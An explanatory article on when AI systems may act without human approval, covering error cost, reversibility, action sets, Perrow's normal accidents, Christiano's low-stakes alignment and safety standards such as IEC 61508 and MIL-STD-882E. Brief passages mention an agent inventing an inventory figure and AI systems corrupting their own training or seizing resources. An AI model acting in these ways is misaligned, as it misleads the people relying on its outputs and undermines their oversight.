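# Error-critical tasks and constrained action sets: criteria for what an AI system may do on its own

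## What are error-critical tasks and constrained action sets?

An *error-critical task* is one in which one or a few errors can cause harm that is severe, hard to undo or hard to catch in time. An *action set* is everything a system can do to the world through its outputs, tools and permissions. A *constrained action set* is one that somebody has deliberately limited in kind, size, rate or operating conditions. Engineers, regulators and AI researchers use both ideas, under various names, to judge whether a machine may act without a person's approval. Much of the thinking predates modern AI and comes from people who studied cockpits, reactors and chemical plants.

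Setting insulin doses for a person with diabetes is an error-critical task, while filtering spam mostly isn't, even if the programs doing them are each wrong once in ten thousand decisions. A spam filter's mistake puts an advertisement in the inbox or leaves a wanted e-mail in the spam folder until its owner looks there. A dosing program's mistake may cause a pump to deliver far more insulin than the body needs, and blood sugar can fall low enough to cause a seizure or death. The insulin can't be removed once it is delivered, though the patient can take sugar or get an emergency injection if somebody notices in time.

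The two programs have similarly small action sets. The sorter picks one of two folders, and the dosing program raises or lowers one flow rate. A manufacturer can constrain the pump further by capping the insulin it may deliver per hour. The cap limits how large the program's errors can be, but not how often it makes them.

*Autonomy* is how far a system decides and acts without a person's approval, not how much it is able to do. A pump that doses overnight while the patient sleeps has more autonomy than one that suggests a dose and waits for the patient to press a button, though both can deliver the same amounts. A *reviewer* is a person or program that checks an output or action before or after it takes effect. The patient who presses the button is a reviewer, and so is a second program that rejects doses above the cap.

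The *operating conditions* are the places, inputs and circumstances in which a system is permitted to work. For an insulin pump, they might be limited to adult patients with a functioning glucose sensor. Engineers call a vehicle's operating conditions its operational design domain. If the sensor fails, the pump needs a *safe fallback*, an action or state that is acceptably safe when the system cannot continue. It might drop to a low fixed rate and sound an alarm. Stopping delivery completely might not be safe, since some patients cannot go long without insulin.

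A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. Too much insulin in the blood is a hazard even when the patient has just eaten a large meal and comes to no harm. *Severity* is how bad the harm is if an error takes effect, and *risk* combines severity with the probability of that harm. A sorter that makes an error every day can therefore carry less risk than a pump that makes one every ten years. Safety engineers give a safety function an *integrity level*, a grade that sets how reliable the function must be or how strictly its makers must develop it.

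### What makes an error costly

The severity of the consequences has little to do with how big the original fault looks. Everyone aboard Air France 447 died when it crashed in 2009. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes how ice had upset the airspeed sensors and the pilots could not cope with the false readings.

*Reversibility* is whether someone can undo the effect of an action, and how much time, money and effort that takes. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority compares two cases in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies that use AI agents, which are programs that plan and act over several steps. An agent that books a meeting for the wrong day can rebook it, but an agent that sends an e-mail to an outside party cannot unsend it. Contracts and sales are even harder to take back because they create obligations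 that other people act on, so reversibility tends to decrease over time.

Duration is therefore a separate matter, which includes both how long the error stands and how long its effects last. One of IMDA's case studies concerns Dayos, an automation company whose ticketing agent handles internal IT requests. Dayos lets the agent settle password resets and access requests without an engineer because it rates them as low in severity and fully reversible. The user who made the request has to confirm the result, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of cases every two weeks. The "fully reversible" rating seems right for password resets but optimistic for access requests. An engineer can revoke a mistaken access right in seconds, but the wrong person keeps whatever they copied in the meantime, and a user who wanted the access is unlikely to object to getting it.

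An error's *detectability* is the chance that someone notices it before it does harm. IMDA's example is a supply-chain agent that makes up an inventory figure. The made-up figure looks like any other, so later steps rely on it and order too much or too little stock. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports from the research literature that people find it harder to identify and correct an AI system's errors as a task grows more complex.

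Noticing an error helps only if someone or something can still stop the harm. *Time to intervene* is the interval between the error and the harm in which this is possible. Cummings puts the lag between human nerve and muscle at about half a second, and says people can sustain focused attention for 20 to 30 minutes. A one-second interval is therefore nearly useless to a human reviewer, though it may be ample for a program. Even an hour is of little use to a reviewer in the fifth hour of a dull monitoring shift.

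An action that does almost no harm once can do damage when it is repeated exactly. Cummings notes that autonomous trucks in mines follow their routes so precisely that they wear ruts into the road, which manned vehicles then struggle to use. No single pass was an error in any ordinary sense, but engineers had to program some randomness into the driving. Software also repeats the same behavior across thousands of users, so a faulty dosing rule would reach every patient whose readings trigger it before anyone had compared two cases.

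Finally, it matters who bears the harm. In *Normal accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished risks to operators, passengers, innocent bystanders and future generations, according to a *Book Review* hosted by Ohio University. Operators know something of the danger and are paid to face it, whereas bystanders have not agreed to it and future generations cannot be asked. When Dayos automates its own help desk, it bears most of the damage from a bad decision, so it has more reason to assess the risk correctly than a firm whose agent acts on strangers.

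### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

Each of these properties describes both an error and its surroundings. Perrow's theory, which he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, is mostly about the surroundings.

Parts fail all the time, so designers provide backups, and a single failure seldom matters. In some systems, however, failures interact in ways that nobody designed, because two parts sit close together or the instruments show the system's state only indirectly. Perrow calls this *interactive complexity*. The people in charge then can't understand the situation for some critical period. They may not see what is happening, or they may see it and not believe it.

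Whether people can recover from a disturbance depends on the system's *coupling*. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method works, and there is little slack in supplies or staff. Any substitute or buffer has to be designed in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, reorder the work or improvise. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, a disturbance spreads faster than anyone can understand it, and attempts to help may make it worse.

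Perrow's case of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* shows the mechanism. Near New Orleans, the ship grazed a submerged wreck that the charts showed at the wrong position and depth. Oil seeped from the gash into the pump room, where the heat thinned it. It then leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. When a trained fire team later opened a door, a series of explosions drove them back. They thought they had met explosive gas, but the explosions came from three small, nearly empty gas tanks stored just inside.

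From such cases Perrow concluded that accidents in these systems are "normal". He meant that they follow from the nature of the system, and said he did not mean that they are frequent. He also doubted the usual remedy of adding redundant components. Drawing on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, he argued that redundancy makes a system more complex, which creates new ways for one cause to disable several parts at once.

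Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this argument about redundancy compelling and describe an accident that supports it. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they think Perrow is far too pessimistic. They point out that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers, and that it is among the least effective. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, fit interlocks, or remove the coupling. Their main example is air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors with tightly controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Designers can also provide protection, such as lifeboats,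 without foreseeing every way a ship might sink.

The two sides are closer than this sounds, because Perrow himself cites air traffic control as a system that became less complex and less tightly coupled. They disagree about how often such changes work. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, decoupled designs can "usually" achieve the same basic goals, but they don't count cases to show it, and they admit that designers choose tight coupling because it often brings more function and efficiency. Perrow calls accidents inevitable without giving a rate, and that claim is hard to test. Both sides agree that complexity and coupling raise the danger.

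Failures may interact unexpectedly without amounting to a normal accident if people have enough time to solve the problem, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Normal Accidents*. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a US health agency's patient-safety site, describes many medical organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled. The same dosing error could therefore be easier to contain in a clinic than on a hospital ward.

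### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar comparison between the speed of harm and the speed of correction while looking for a manageable piece of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

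If that holds, he argues, the familiar worry that a model trained on past inputs may behave badly when the inputs change matters much less. In a low-stakes setting, its developers can train it on the new cases and wait for it to adapt. Each mistake does little harm, and so does the whole period of adaptation. They do not have to anticipate rare and treacherous inputs. The main remaining problem is finding a good objective to train on, which researchers call outer alignment.

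He also gives a formal version. A system makes $T$ decisions in sequence. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned system would ever after. Let $\rho$ be a bound on how much any one output can change that value, and let $k$ be the delay in retraining, so that by decision $t+k$ the developers have trained the system on everything up to decision $t$. The low-stakes goal is to lose no more, compared with an aligned system, than

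$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T}).$$

The $O$ hides a constant factor. To see where the bound comes from, write $y^*_t$ for the aligned output at step $t$ and $y_t$ for the actual one. Since $U_t$ already assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on, $U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t)$. The total loss then splits into one term per decision:

$$U_0(y^*_0) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \left[ U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t) \right].$$

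Sums of this type are standard in the theory of online learning, where a system learns as it goes. For convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions, where every local minimum is a global minimum, the usual training method keeps the sum within a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$.

Suppose $\rho = 1$, $k = 100$ and the hidden constant is 1. After a million decisions, the bound is 100,000 units, or a tenth of a unit per decision. After a hundred million, it is a million units, or a hundredth per decision. The bound per decision keeps shrinking as long as the system runs. This is reassuring for the mail sorter, where a unit might be a minute of annoyance. But for the insulin pump, $\rho$ includes a death, which later correct doses can't make up for. Christiano says the bound is meaningful only when $\rho k$, the total damage possible before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake.

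He acknowledges that the proof does not carry over to neural networks, because their losses are not convex, and he relies on a heuristic argument that something similar will hold. He also acknowledges that nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly. Perrow's tanker example suggests that $\rho$ may be unknown too. In a complex, tightly coupled system, a decision can look low-stakes until its effects reach another part of the system. A designer estimating the possible damage from a slight graze would probably not have included the ship's engine room.

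Low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. The definition requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, which already limits their action sets. Even then, Christiano warns, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", each too obscure for humans to understand. An undated set of notes titled *low vs high stakes alignment* defines a high-stakes setting as one where the concern is that no particular action should cause something really bad. The notes add that high-stakes problems are not necessarily harder. This fits the definition, since a guard against a single disastrous action doesn't also have to prevent harm that accumulates slowly. Error-critical tasks are high-stakes in this sense, whereas the mine's rutted road was a low-stakes problem that was fixed by retuning the trucks.

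### Action set and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much humans are involved.

A diagram in the framework compares four versions of a software-engineering agent by the size of their action sets and their level of autonomy. With a small action set and little autonomy, the agent can list the contents of directories but needs approval to read a particular file, and it cannot write files or access the web. With the same small action set but more autonomy, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but it still cannot change anything or access external systems. With a large action set and little autonomy,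 it can browse the web and modify files, but only if a human approves each step or it follows a fixed procedure. With a large action set and high autonomy, it browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys new features on its own.

Two ways of constraining an agent may look equally cautious on paper but fail differently. An agent that can read everything but change nothing works without supervision and cannot delete a database, whatever mistakes it makes. This constraint prevents damage to files but not every kind of harm, since the agent could still put a secret into its report. An agent that needs approval at each step could delete the database if its reviewer isn't paying attention.

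The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of its action set. IMDA describes "computer use" agents, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. That one tool lets an agent do nearly anything a person can do by clicking and typing.

### Earlier criteria for automation

The oldest criteria did not include the harm from errors. In 1951, a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, drew up what became known as Fitts's list. As Cummings reproduces it, the list compares humans and machines only on speed, power, consistency, memory, reasoning and a few other abilities. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Their scale does not include criteria for choosing a level.

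In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) advise designers on how much to automate. They apply levels of automation separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers are first to check how a given level affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider secondary criteria, including how reliable the automation is and how much harm its decisions and actions do when they turn out badly. For high-stakes decisions and actions, the researchers recommend low to moderate automation, as Irons and colleagues summarise it. Their reason is that a person who has been out of the loop copes badly when the machine fails and hands over. This reason is weaker where no human could step in quickly enough anyway.

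Cummings prefers to start with how uncertain a task is. In her account, machines suit routine, well-rehearsed tasks with reliable sensors, while tasks full of unknowns need human judgment. By that test, some error-critical work is a good candidate for automation. Aircraft, for example, have been landing themselves for years, more precisely and smoothly than pilots do.

Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, proposed sorting decision problems along two independent dimensions: predictability and cost per error. He made the proposal in a *Harvard Business Review* article, which NYU Stern's *In a feature article, Professor Vasant Dhar discusses artificial intelligence* (2016) excerpts. He based the framework on 25 years of building prediction systems in finance, healthcare, education and sports. In a framework like this, a high cost per error does not rule out automation, but it raises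 the predictability required of a machine.

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed public preferences for automating 100 tasks. In about a thousand responses, they found no task for which the average respondent preferred full automation. Preferences correlated more closely with trust in the machine than with risk. Each task received only about ten responses, split evenly between two versions of the questionnaire, and agreement among them was low, so the survey is better evidence of general attitudes in 2019 than of preferences about any one task.

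These schemes all classify how much of a given task to hand over. That is reasonable for an autopilot or a credit-scoring model, because the task largely determines what the machine can do. It works less well for an agent with a browser and a password, because its action set includes sending money even though its task may be to tidy a calendar.

### Error cost against action set

Setting the cost of errors against the size of the action set gives a grid with four cells.

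| | Small action set | Large action set |
|---|---|---|
| **Low error cost** | Dayos's ticketing agent, resetting passwords | OpenClaw, compiling research on a spare machine without private data |
| **High error cost** | Airbus A320 flight control, holding a glide after total engine failure | OpenClaw, on a work computer with access to sensitive files and payments |

The Airbus system was operating when US Airways flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River in 2009. Cummings explains that after a complete engine failure, the A320's computers trim the aircraft, calculate the ideal glide speed and adjust the pitch, which pilots find difficult to maintain by hand. An error in these tasks could kill everyone on board, but the system's action set is limited to a few control movements. The captain made the decision to land on the river rather than at an airport.

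OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users instruct through chat applications such as Telegram and Slack, appears twice because its cell depends on where it is installed. It launched with limited security controls. IMDA advises against running it in its default configuration in mission-critical environments, installing it on primary devices that hold sensitive data, and building a single agent with unrestricted access. The same program can run on a spare machine or a work computer, so a classification has to apply to a deployment rather than to a model or product.

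The axes are also not fully independent. Each added permission makes more outcomes possible, some of them bad, so errors in a system with a large action set tend not to stay minor. One employee pasting in a company password is enough to make them serious. To guard against this drift, Dayos keeps its agent away from production deployments, security changes and permission modifications, which make up about a tenth of the tickets.

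## How does safety engineering grade functions by the harm of failure?

To decide how well to build a shutdown valve, an engineer needs finer grades than the "high" and "low" harm used in a four-cell grid. Industries have written such grades, most of them long before neural networks were considered for controlling valves. All the grades take severity into account, but they differ in what they combine it with.

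### Failure rates for safety functions

The most general scheme is IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. Several industries have derived their own standards from it. The standard applies to *safety functions*, which put or keep equipment in a safe state when a particular dangerous event threatens. For example, closing the feed valve on a chemical tank when the pressure gets too high is a safety function.

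Engineers assign each function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level permits one-tenth as many dangerous failures as the level below it.

| Level | Used on demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Used often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
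| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

The middle column is for functions that the plant needs no more than once a year, such as the valve. A stuck valve does no harm until the pressure rises, so engineers use the probability that it is stuck at that moment. The program that sets the flow of an insulin pump works all the time, and a dangerous failure can start to do harm straight away, so engineers count failures per hour. The two columns roughly correspond because a year has 8,760 hours, or nearly $10^4$. The probability that a SIL 3 function in continuous use fails dangerously within a year is about the same as the probability that a SIL 3 valve fails when it is needed.

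Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without the function to the risk they will tolerate. Suppose the pressure in the tank would become dangerous once in 10 years, and the owner will tolerate a burst no more than once in 50,000 years. The valve may then fail on at most one demand in 5,000, a probability of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, which falls within SIL 3. If a burst would only ruin a batch of paint, the owner might tolerate one every 500 years. The valve could then fail on one demand in 50, which falls within SIL 1.

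The rates apply to one function in one installation, so they can sound more reassuring than they are. A SIL 4 pump controller at the worse end of its band fails dangerously once in 100 million hours on average, or about once in 11,400 years. If a hundred thousand patients wore such pumps around the clock, about nine dangerous failures would occur each year.

Failure rates suit parts that break at random. A programming mistake is a *systematic failure*, meaning it has a definite cause in the design and recurs until someone changes the design. For these failures, the safety integrity level (SIL) determines how strict the development methods must be. Whether any test could confirm a rate as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour is a separate problem.

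### What the driver can still do

Car makers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Their analysts grade a hazard without estimating how often the part will fail. Instead, they give each hazardous event three marks:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often a car is in the situation where the failure would be dangerous. E4 means more than about a tenth of operating time.
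- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how likely the driver, or someone else nearby, is to avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99 people in 100 could avoid it, at C2 at least 90, and at C3 fewer than 90.

Together the three marks determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. Hazards below A need only the manufacturer's ordinary quality management. If no mark is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the marks, where a sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

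If a power-steering motor suddenly pulls the wheel to one side on a motorway, the collision can kill at that speed (S3), and cars spend much of their time on motorways (E4). With severity and exposure fixed, the grade depends on how many drivers could hold the lane against the motor. If the motor is weak enough that nearly every driver could, the hazard is C1 and gets ASIL B. If it is strong enough that one driver in twenty could not, the hazard is C2 and gets ASIL C. If one in five could not, it is C3 and gets ASIL D.

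In a car without a driver, nobody can pull the wheel back. Unless other road users can get out of the way, even the weak motor's fault is then C3. Its grade rises from B to D for the same motor, because the safety case had relied partly on the driver's reactions. The designers could add a device that corrects the motor, but that device would be a safety function with strict requirements of its own.

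Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, assigns software to one of five levels based on the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. Level A covers catastrophic effects and Level E covers faults with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 26 at Level D and none at Level E.

### Severity crossed with control

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, comes closest to the grid of error harm and action set, because it grades software by both the severity of a possible mishap and how much control the software has. It defines four categories of severity. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause death, permanent total disability, significant irreversible damage to the environment, or a loss of at least 10 million dollars. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people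 in hospital, do significant but reversible damage to the environment, or cause a loss of at least 1 million dollars. Marginal mishaps include injuries that make someone miss a day of work and losses of at least 100,000 dollars, and anything less is negligible.

For hazards in general, engineers combine severity with the probability of the mishap to get a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. The Department requires a different approach for software, because it considers the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine and impossible to base on historical data. A valve maker can count failures among thousands of identical valves in similar service, but programmers usually write software for one application, so there is no comparable population, and every copy contains the same mistakes. A flaw that appears only when two messages arrive in the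 wrong order may never show up in testing, then show up daily after someone changes the network.

Engineers therefore place the software in one of five control categories and combine that category with the severity of the harm a failure could cause. The numbers in the four right-hand columns are the resulting *software criticality index*.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
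|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything to detect an error and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another party must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
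| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but no action by the operator is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and provides no safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the *level of rigor*, which is how deeply engineers must examine the software. At index 1, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2, they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

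For catastrophic mishaps, the index runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 as the software's control decreases. Adding a safety mechanism that has time to intervene moves the software from category 1 to category 2, but if failure can kill, the index stays at 1 and engineers still have to analyse the code. Between categories 4 and 5, the index jumps from 3 to 5 and testing is no longer required. The judgment that a program has no safety impact is therefore very important, because once it is made, nobody has to do the work that might prove it wrong.

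The insulin pump shows how the two axes differ, though only as a comparison, because medical devices have their own software classes. A pump that doses overnight with nothing to stop a fatal error is in category 1 and has index 1. If an independent circuit can detect the error and halt the pump in time, the pump moves to category 2 but keeps index 1. If the pump only suggests a dose, which the patient must confirm by pressing a button, and several independent safeguards back this up, it is in category 3 and has index 2.

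The button may deserve less credit than that. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a US Air Force test centre, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical applications between 0.001 and 0.1 in its safety rules, *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). If a human action is a major safeguard, analysts there must rate the mishap as at least "occasional", the middle of the five probability levels for hazards that remain.

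Capping the hourly dose reduces severity instead. If the cap is low enough that the worst outcome is one patient spending a day in hospital without lasting injury, the mishap counts as only marginal. The autonomous pump's index then moves from 1 to a less strict 3, a bigger change than the button achieved. But if the cap fails, the fatal outcome is possible again, so whatever enforces the cap now needs the strict analysis. This is usually worthwhile because a limiter is much simpler than a dosing program.

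Under *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), engineers start with an identified hazard, find the control category and the index, carry out the tasks, and use the results to reassess the risk. If they skip the tasks, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The program manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk. The standard stresses that the software matrix determines how much evidence engineers need before they can assess the risk, and is not itself an assessment.

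### The overdue revision

The standard has no guidance on AI, as Green (2023) noted in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*. The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. In a cover letter that Green reproduces, its drafters observed that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. They called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". Their draft had places for an AI criticality matrix and an AI criticality index, but both were unfinished.

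More than five years later, 882F does not seem to have appeared. The Air Force did publish Change 1, the first amendment to 882E, which a standards catalogue lists as *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). In their slides *MIL-STD-882E*, Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) link the amendment to a plan for reducing harm to civilians and do not connect it to AI. They also report that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that the group's parent working group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting a non-government one. In May 2026, Arnold Engineering Development Complex was still basing its rules on 882E with Change 1.

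Engineers can still grade AI under the current text. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for defence procurement staff, says to assess hazards from AI and autonomy through the same process. A neural network that steers a missile belongs in category 1, just as hand-written code would. The tasks are harder to apply, because analysing the code reveals little when the behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights set by training. Green describes how Bruce Nagy of the US Navy tried to fill this gap by writing fourteen tasks for AI functions, covering everything from requirements to testing. The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has been working on its own adaptation, which Mutuel (2024) presented in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*.

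### Four regions for nuclear AI

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) have produced a coarser scheme made for AI. Their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sorts AI systems by how significant a failure would be and how autonomous the system is.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI operates with supervision or alone |
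|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three | Region four |
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one | Region two |

Regions three and four differ in whether anyone can check the output in time. A region-three system might help engineers design or maintain a safety system. They can verify its output before acting on it, but an error they miss could be serious, so the regulators call for a robust verification process. A region-four system might run AI-optimised control and protection algorithms. People may be technically able to verify its outputs, but not within a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failure.

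The regulators do not attach numbers to the regions or treat region four as forbidden. They say the consequences of failure may sometimes be so great that using AI would be very hard to justify, but in other cases the benefit may outweigh the risk. Their example is a machine that takes over hazardous work from people who handle radioactive material in a sealed glove box. The risk that the AI damages the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that the workers avoid.

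An AI system in the lower half of the grid can still affect safety indirectly. In one example, a system analyses maintenance data from a nuclear plant's turbine to find jobs that the operator could cut. The system moves no control rods, but reducing maintenance may cause more unnecessary turbine shutdowns. These are mostly a commercial problem, though they can also lead to reactor shutdowns, each of which puts a demand on the reactor's safety systems.

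Suppose a protection system fails on one demand in 10,000, and demands rise from one every two years to two a year. The expected rate of failed shutdowns quadruples, from one in 20,000 years to one in 5,000, even though the protection system is no less reliable. Under IEC 61508, the function also no longer counts as low-demand, so the engineers chose its safety integrity level using the wrong failure targets. Under the military standard, an analyst who considered the tool only as a way to read maintenance records might well have put it in category 5.

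### Sorting AI by its place in the safety system

A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC has given tools like this a grade of their own. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) is the final draft of TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The committee proposes a *usage level* that depends on where the AI sits in relation to a safety function:

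- At level A, the AI runs inside the safety-related system. The level is A1 if the AI can make the function's decisions automatically, and A2 if it can't, for instance because it only diagnoses faults.
- At level B, engineers use the AI only while they develop the system. B1 and B2 again depend on whether automated decisions are possible in the function.
- At level C, the AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly. The committee's example is a technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, which is exactly what the turbine tool does.
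- At level D, the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two, for example with a sandbox that isolates the AI's software.

The second axis is the *technology class*, which reflects how well engineers can justify trusting the AI. In Class I, they can develop and review the AI under existing functional-safety standards, which is plausible for a transparent model of a well-understood physical relationship. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that establish the necessary properties. In Class III, they know of no such methods.

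Neither axis measures severity. An A1 function might prevent a bruised finger or an explosion, so engineers still need a SIL or something like it. They use the committee's scheme to determine whether the usual ways of reaching that SIL apply to the AI. Often those methods don't apply, and the committee notes that some standards explicitly forbid AI. One reason is that training data may miss rare but critical conditions. Another is that a model that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

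ISO and IEC published the finished report, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), in January 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as its own *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Its successor is a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, experts on AI and on functional safety are writing the series together. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, will contain examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

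### Matrices that rank risks wrongly

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) criticized sorting risks into boxes by probability and severity. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, lines of equal risk run diagonally or curve across the matrix, but the boxes are rectangular, so some boxes must contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours.

The general risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E can give a higher risk rating to the hazard with the smaller expected loss. In the standard's example figures, "remote" covers probabilities from one in a million to one in a thousand, and "occasional" covers those from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. A hazard that could destroy a 10-million-dollar aircraft with a probability of two in a million is catastrophic and remote, which makes the risk serious. A hazard that could do 900,000 dollars' worth of damage with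 a probability of nine in a thousand is marginal and occasional, which makes the risk only medium. But the expected loss is 20 dollars for the first and 8,100 dollars for the second. Cox showed that when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones frequent, as they often are, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

The unevenness may be deliberate. Arnold Engineering Development Complex tells its analysts that its matrix isn't logarithmically scaled on both axes, so a step down in severity isn't proportional to a step down in probability, and it attributes this to an aversion to hazards. Many people would give more weight to one death than to any number of dented panels. This could justify putting the aircraft first, though perhaps not at a ratio of 400 to 1. It can't justify treating two threats to the same aircraft alike because both are "remote", when one has a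 probability of two in a million and the other nine in ten thousand.

A better defence is that engineers use the matrix only for coarse sorting. Cox proposed a minimum condition, that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The military matrix meets this condition with the example probabilities, counting only money, since a high risk has an expected loss of at least 10,000 dollars and a low risk less than 1,000. The Department also prefers representative numerical data to verbal labels when they exist. A program manager choosing between two safeguards should use those numbers, because choosing by the colour of the box may lead to the wrong safeguard.

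This problem affects ISO 26262 less than its simple addition suggests. Each step in controllability from C1 to C3 means that roughly ten times as many people can't avoid the harm, and the upper steps in exposure are also about tenfold, so adding the marks is roughly the same as multiplying probabilities. Severity has no such scale, so Cox's objection still applies there. The objection applies differently to the software matrix in 882E, which has no probability axis and so doesn't estimate expected loss. For that matrix, the concern is whether engineers' effort goes where it prevents the most harm, and the standard contains no data on that.

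### Harm without a failure

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and one of Perrow's critics, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified, a problem that better numbers would not solve. One of her standard cases is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded in 1999, as engineers knew they might. The software registered the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software each worked as specified, but the designers hadn't accounted for how they would interact, so a lower failure rate in either would have made no difference.

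Green lists seven of Leveson's lessons, as the researcher Roel Dobbe applied them to AI, including that reliable components do not make a system safe and that reliable software is not necessarily safe. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the harms to avoid and maps who or what controls each process, with what commands and what feedback. Analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, given when it is dangerous, mistimed, or too long or too short. For example, an ordinary dose from the insulin pump could kill a patient just after a nurse has given an injection that is not recorded in the pump, even if every part of the pump works perfectly.

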